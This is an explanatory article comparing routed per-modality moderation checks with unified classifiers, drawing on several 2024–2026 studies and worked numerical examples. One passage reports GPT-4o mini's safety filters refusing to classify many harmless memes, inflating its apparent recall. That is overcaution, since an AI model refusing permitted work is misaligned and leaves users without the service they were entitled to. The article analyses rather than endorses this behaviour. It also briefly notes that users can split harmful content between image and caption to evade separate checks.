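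Developers who buy a moderation service have to do this testing too. When OpenAI tested omni-moderation on text in September 2024, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier, ranged from 0.64 for threatening harassment to 0.95 for sexual content. A single threshold for all categories would therefore give very uneven results. Those scores are for text, so developers have to test the model on images themselves.

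Thresholds also go out of date. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide warns that the company plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so policies based on its scores may need recalibration. A developer should keep the test items fixed, rescore them after every update, and reset each threshold from the new scores of the harmless items. The same applies when a speech or character recogniser changes, because the text check will then receive different transcripts. Between updates, a sudden change in the share of images or recordings flagged is a reason to rerun the test, though users may simply have started posting different things.

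## Whether routing removes the misses or moves them

Routing each input to its own check helps only if the whole system misses less harm than one shared classifier would. The closest thing to a direct comparison uses memes. A meme's picture and caption normally arrive together, but either can be missing when a link breaks or text extraction fails.

### One classifier against fallbacks

Antar, Ador and colleagues (2026), in *UniSafe*, trained a single classifier that accepts a meme's image, its text or both. Frozen CLIP-style encoders produce the embeddings, and a small network for each modality maps them into a new shared space. The classifier averages whichever of the resulting vectors, z_image and z_text, are available and applies one set of weights:

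s = w · (average of the available vectors) + b

During training, the researchers dropped each part of a meme with 30% probability so that the classifier would learn to work with what was left. They also added an alignment term, a multiple of ‖z_image − z_text‖², which pulls a meme's image and text vectors together.

When a meme has both an image and text, the rival system uses a fusion classifier, which reads both embeddings together. When either is missing, it uses a classifier trained only on images or only on text. The table gives AUROC on Hateful Memes, a public benchmark, for both systems and for two reduced versions of UniSafe.

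| Input | UniSafe | Fusion with fallbacks | UniSafe, no alignment | UniSafe, no random dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and text | 0.6865 | 0.6853 | 0.6869 | 0.6892 |
| Image only | 0.6509 | 0.6518 | 0.6511 | 0.6424 |
| Text only | 0.6489 | 0.6455 | 0.6489 | 0.6479 |

UniSafe and the fallback system are effectively tied. The largest difference between them is 0.0034, while the standard error on each figure is about 0.024 if about half of the 500 test memes are hateful. Both are also weak. If the scores for hateful and non-hateful memes follow bell curves of equal width, a system with an AUROC of 0.6865 catches about 17% of hateful memes at a false-positive rate of 5%.

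The tie is weak evidence about specialists in general, because the fallbacks use the same frozen embeddings as UniSafe. AudioGuard's large lead came from a model trained to recognise voices, which provided information the general models lacked. The fallback system also never sends a complete meme to separate checks, and it can't choose the wrong route because the missing part determines the route.

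Removing the alignment term, which directly shortens the distance between the modalities, changed no result by more than 0.0004. This result doesn't support the gap view, but it is a poor test of that view because a meme's picture and caption rarely mean the same thing, and Antar and colleagues don't report how far apart the image and text vectors were.

Separate AUROCs also can't show whether the threshold has shifted. The paper reports accuracy at a threshold only for complete memes, of which UniSafe classified 58.3% correctly. A classifier given only the images got 59.3% right, even though its AUROC was lower.

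Random dropping seems to matter more than alignment, but the evidence is weak. Image-only AUROC was 0.0085 lower without random dropping, but the two versions' scores also varied across repeated training runs, with standard deviations of 0.0063 and 0.0039.

UniSafe's design also limits what it can detect. Because the classifier is linear, the score for a complete meme is exactly the average of the scores its parts would get alone:

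s(image, text) = ½ s(image) + ½ s(text)

Suppose image 1 is hateful with caption A and image 2 is hateful with caption B, but both images are harmless with the captions swapped. The two hateful pairings then have the same total score as the two harmless ones, so the classifier can't score both hateful memes above both harmless ones. Although UniSafe is a single classifier, it does no better on such memes than averaging the scores of two separate checks. Antar and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may work badly when the correct label depends on a conflict between image and text.

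### Routing text by type of threat

The best evidence on router error comes from text, so it applies to modalities only by analogy. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) built RouteGuard, whose router is a language model that labels a conversation with the types of threat it may contain. There are five types: unsafe behaviour by AI agents, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct, and social risks such as hate speech. For each type labelled, a small guard trained on that type checks the conversation, and the system flags it if any guard detects a violation. If the router assigns no label, the conversation passes as safe without being checked by a guard.

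The researchers collected 32,460 labelled conversations from nine datasets and kept two of them out of training to serve as unfamiliar data. The table compares RouteGuard with single models trained on the same data and with four simpler routers that use the same specialists.

| System | Accuracy, familiar data | Accuracy, unfamiliar data | F1 for unsafe, unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouteGuard, 4B router | 89.21 | 86.76 | 66.05 |
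| RouteGuard, 8B router | 89.19 | 87.09 | 66.33 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 89.17 | 83.13 | 46.43 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 88.20 | 84.77 | 66.11 |
| Same specialists, simpler routers | 71.33–80.06 | 79.53–83.90 | 29.47–54.09 |

On familiar data, RouteGuard beats the best single model by 0.04 points, or about two conversations in a test set of roughly 5,160. With simpler routers, the same specialists scored 9 to 18 points lower. RouteGuard's smallest router, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 86.28%, below the 87.41% of a single model the same size.

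The gain on unfamiliar data looks better, but it probably doesn't come from catching more harm. Accuracy and F1 together determine what share of all the conversations a system correctly flagged:

correctly flagged = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (2 × (1 − F1))

This gives 12.7% for RouteGuard with the 8B router and 14.9% for Llama Guard 3. If both metrics cover the same conversations, RouteGuard caught about 14% fewer harmful ones, and its accuracy gain came from raising fewer false alarms. A different threshold might have reversed this result.

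The specialists themselves were often better than a single model. On the agent safety categories, the smallest specialist had an average F1 of 94.37, compared with 80.64 for a single model of the same size. On cybersecurity, the figures were 83.68 and 80.62. Very little of this advantage appeared in the overall verdict, perhaps because naming the exact violation takes more expertise than noticing that something is wrong.

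The router also acts as a general harm classifier, because it can let a conversation through without sending it to any specialist. The system's recall therefore can't exceed the share of harmful conversations that the router sends to at least one specialist.

Routing by modality avoids some of this, because a file's format usually shows whether it is a photograph or a recording. The router can still make errors when the right route depends on the content, such as whether a picture contains lettering that needs character recognition or whether a recording contains speech. Sending every input down every plausible route would avoid these errors, but the false positives from all the checks would accumulate.

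### Harm that neither part contains

Even a perfect router can't help if it splits a message so that no check receives both the image and the text. *VLSU*, from Apple (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), is the largest study of this problem. Its benchmark has 8,187 pairs of a real image and a written query. Annotators labelled the image alone, the text alone and the combination as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline content refers to a harmful subject without promoting harm.

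General-purpose models instructed to classify the pairs were right about 90% of the time when the image, the text and the combination were all unsafe. When only the combination was unsafe, accuracy (here the same as recall) fell to 20–55%. This second group probably has only around 40 pairs, so the standard error on a single model's figure is about 8 points.

In 34% of the wrong verdicts on pairs, the model had judged the image and the text correctly when it saw each alone. Better specialists would not fix those errors, but they might help with the rest, where the model had misjudged at least one part.

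The same models tended to flag a pair whenever any part was unsafe, even if the combination was acceptable, as with an educational question about a disturbing historical photograph. A system of separate checks would do the same by design, so a single model that receives the whole message doesn't necessarily judge it as a whole. Instructing models to analyse each part and then the combination raised GPT-4o's F1 from 45.8 to 54.4 but did not improve Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Palaskar and colleagues did not test dedicated guard models.

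Their data allow a rough estimate of how well perfect separate checks would do. Suppose one check labels every image as the annotators did, another does the same for every text, and the system flags a pair if either part is unsafe. It would miss the roughly 6% of harmful pairs in which neither part is unsafe alone, and it would wrongly flag about a fifth of the pairs that aren't harmful. These figures are approximate because the paper counts pairs of annotators, not items, for each combination of labels. They also depend on the benchmark's mix of cases, which may be very different from what people send to a moderation service.

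### Describing the parts first

*VLSU* contains few cases in which two harmless parts form a harmful combination. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) introduces MuPHI, a benchmark of 659 memes that are harmful in this way and 971 harmless controls. Many of the harmful memes have a matching control with the same picture and a different caption. In one harmful meme, a picture of a machine with dollar bills coming out of it and the words "look like a million bucks" together suggest counterfeiting.

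A model that combines picture and words should flag the harmful version in each pair and pass the harmless one. The best model and prompt did this for 35% of 457 pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. It is unclear whether this comparison included GPT-5.5, the strongest model on the benchmark overall. On 96 test memes, a judge model rated six open models' descriptions of the picture and the words as adequate at least 87.5% of the time, but the models explained why the combination was harmful in only 52–76% of cases, depending on the model and prompt.

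Saha and colleagues also tried a prompt that made the model describe each part separately before judging the combination. This raised the average F1 of the open models by 17.5 points, mostly by reducing false alarms. With a plain prompt, these models had caught 88–98% of the harmful memes but wrongly flagged 52–85% of the harmless ones.

GPT-5.5 had no such excess to correct. With the plain prompt, it caught 35 of 48 harmful memes and wrongly flagged 5 of 48 harmless ones. When it described the parts first, it caught 31 and wrongly flagged 4. In one of the newly missed memes, the model identified the sexual meaning that the combination created but then applied too narrow a definition of harm. A change of four memes is weak evidence, but all five verdicts that went from right to wrong were on harmful memes.

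The prompt only partly separates the checks, because one model still sees the whole meme and can refer back to the picture. An image check that passes on only the verdict "safe" gives a later stage much less information. Even a perfect caption check and a perfect image check would both return "safe" for the money printer.

### Filters that act before the parts are combined

Separate checks can also stop a capable model from judging the combination of image and text at all. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (Selvanayagam and Kurti, 2025) reports that GPT-4o mini refused to classify 144 of 500 memes from Hateful Memes. When the researchers sent the images from those 144 memes again without the captions, the model refused 72 and accepted the other 72.

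Selvanayagam and Kurti conclude that one filter screens images and another screens text before the model combines them. They inferred this from outside OpenAI's system, and the model itself may have produced some of the refusals. The evidence for a text filter is also weaker than the even split suggests. They never sent the captions alone, so a refusal they attribute to the text could have been a reaction to the image and text together. In the second request, they also asked the model to describe the image instead of looking for hate, which could have made a refusal less likely.

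Refusals clearly hit harmless memes, though. One of the rejected images was a popular picture of Leonardo DiCaprio laughing, and one of the captions referred to India's evolution since independence. The paper's figures imply at least 31 such cases. It counts all 144 refusals as "hateful" verdicts, but only 113 of the system's "hateful" verdicts were correct. (The paper says that its accuracy figures leave out the refusals, but its table of results adds up to 487 memes, which includes them.)

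Overall, the system caught 113 of 125 hateful memes and wrongly flagged 104 of 362 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 29%. Much of the high recall may therefore come from indiscriminate refusal. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, note that some guardrails behave differently just because an image is present.

### When routing gives fewer misses overall

An invented example shows how routing can reduce total misses while increasing one kind. A unified classifier catches 69% of the harm that lies within an image. A specialist catches 95%, but the router sends only 90% of these images to it, and the checks that receive the rest catch 30%. Routing therefore catches

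0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885

of harm within images. For joint harm, the unified classifier catches 50% and the separate checks catch 15%. Both systems have a total false-positive rate of 2%.

If a share j of the harmful traffic is joint harm and the rest lies within images, overall recall is

unified: 0.69(1 − j) + 0.50j = 0.69 − 0.19j

routed: 0.885(1 − j) + 0.15j = 0.885 − 0.735j

The two are equal at j = 0.195/0.545, or about 36%. The table gives the expected misses among 1,000 harmful messages.

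| Joint harm | All misses, unified | All misses, routed | Joint harm missed, unified | Joint harm missed, routed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 310 | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 329 | 189 | 50 | 85 |
| 20% | 348 | 262 | 100 | 170 |
| 36% | 378 | 380 | 180 | 306 |
| 50% | 405 | 483 | 250 | 425 |

Routing reduces total misses until joint harm exceeds about 36% of harmful traffic, but it misses more joint harm whenever there is any. When joint harm is 10% of harmful traffic, total recall clearly improves, but the number of missed joint-harm messages rises from 50 to 85. An operator who reported only total recall might not notice that increase.

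Whether that trade is acceptable depends on how serious each kind of miss is. At 10%, routing catches about 175 harmful images that would otherwise be missed, but misses 35 more cases of joint harm. It does more harm than good only if missing a case of joint harm is more than five times as bad as missing a harmful image. That could be true if the joint harm were mostly threats of suicide and the harmful images were mostly mild nudity.

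Router accuracy also matters, but less than one might expect with these numbers. Without any joint harm, routing matches the unified classifier when 60% of routes are right. If joint harm makes up 20% of harmful traffic, about 73% of routes must be right. Once joint harm exceeds about 43%, even a perfect router would do worse than the unified classifier, because the remaining losses come from separating the parts of an input.

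The share of joint harm can also rise after a service switches to routing. If the new system checks pictures and captions separately, people can avoid detection by splitting a harmful message between the two. Measurements of traffic under the old system may therefore underestimate the share after the switch.

### Adding a joint check

Supporters of routing can reply that a service can also keep a classifier that receives the whole message. The specialists would handle harm within one part, and this classifier would look for harm in the combination. In the invented example, the old unified classifier could do this job.

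The joint check would restore much of the lost recall but add false positives. To keep the total false positive rate at or below 2%, the developer could raise both thresholds, allowing 1% for the joint check and 1% for the routed specialists. The table shows the resulting recall if scores follow bell curves of equal width. The third row assumes that one component catches everything the other does, and the fourth assumes that their errors are independent.

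| System | Harm within images | Joint harm |
|---|---|---|
| Unified classifier alone | 69% | 50% |
| Routed specialists alone | 88.5% | 15% |
| Specialists and joint check, full overlap | 84% | 39% |
| Specialists and joint check, independent errors | 94% | 45% |

With full overlap, the combined system beats the unified classifier until joint harm reaches about 59% of harmful traffic, instead of 36%. But in both cases it misses more joint harm than the unified classifier did alone, because its joint check is allowed fewer false positives. The developer could give the joint check a larger share of the 2% false-positive allowance, but that would lower recall on images.

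A joint check also uses much of the computation that routing might have saved, because it has to run on every message with more than one part, even when each part looks harmless. Selvanayagam and Kurti propose, but did not test, an arrangement that needs less computation, in which quick checks of each part let obviously safe content through and only uncertain cases reach a joint check. Unless the quick checks also cover how the parts fit together, this arrangement would pass the messages that a joint check is meant to catch, such as the money printer and its caption.

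Another option is to combine the specialists' outputs with rules, as AudioGuard does. This works when someone has anticipated the combination and the specialists report the relevant cues. For example, to catch a picture of a machine printing money with a caption about looking rich, the system would need a specialist that reports the machine, even though the picture alone violates no policy, and a rule that links the machine to the caption.

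Training a reliable joint check is also difficult. Saha and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on labelled memes from MuPHI. Its F1 was 91.6 on new MuPHI memes but averaged only 59.6 on three other collections. They then trained models with a method that also rewards them for citing and connecting evidence from the image and text. For models trained on any collection except Hateful Memes, the method raised F1 in all 27 tests on unfamiliar collections, by 2.5 points on average. It lowered F1 in seven of nine tests for models trained on Hateful Memes, possibly because that collection's labels are inconsistent.

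None of the studies discussed here measures how much harm a joint check and specialists catch together. The fallback system in *UniSafe* comes closest, but it runs only one classifier on each meme, either the fusion classifier or a single-modality one. RouteGuard includes no images.

A fair test would compare a unified classifier, routed specialists, and specialists with a joint check on the same messages at the same total false-positive rate. The messages would need to include some with harm in one part, some that are harmful only when their parts are combined, and some that are harmless despite an alarming part. *VLSU* has all three kinds, but only about 150 to 200 harmful pairs in which neither part is unsafe alone. With so few of these pairs, a drop in recall from 50% to 39% would be just large enough to distinguish from chance.
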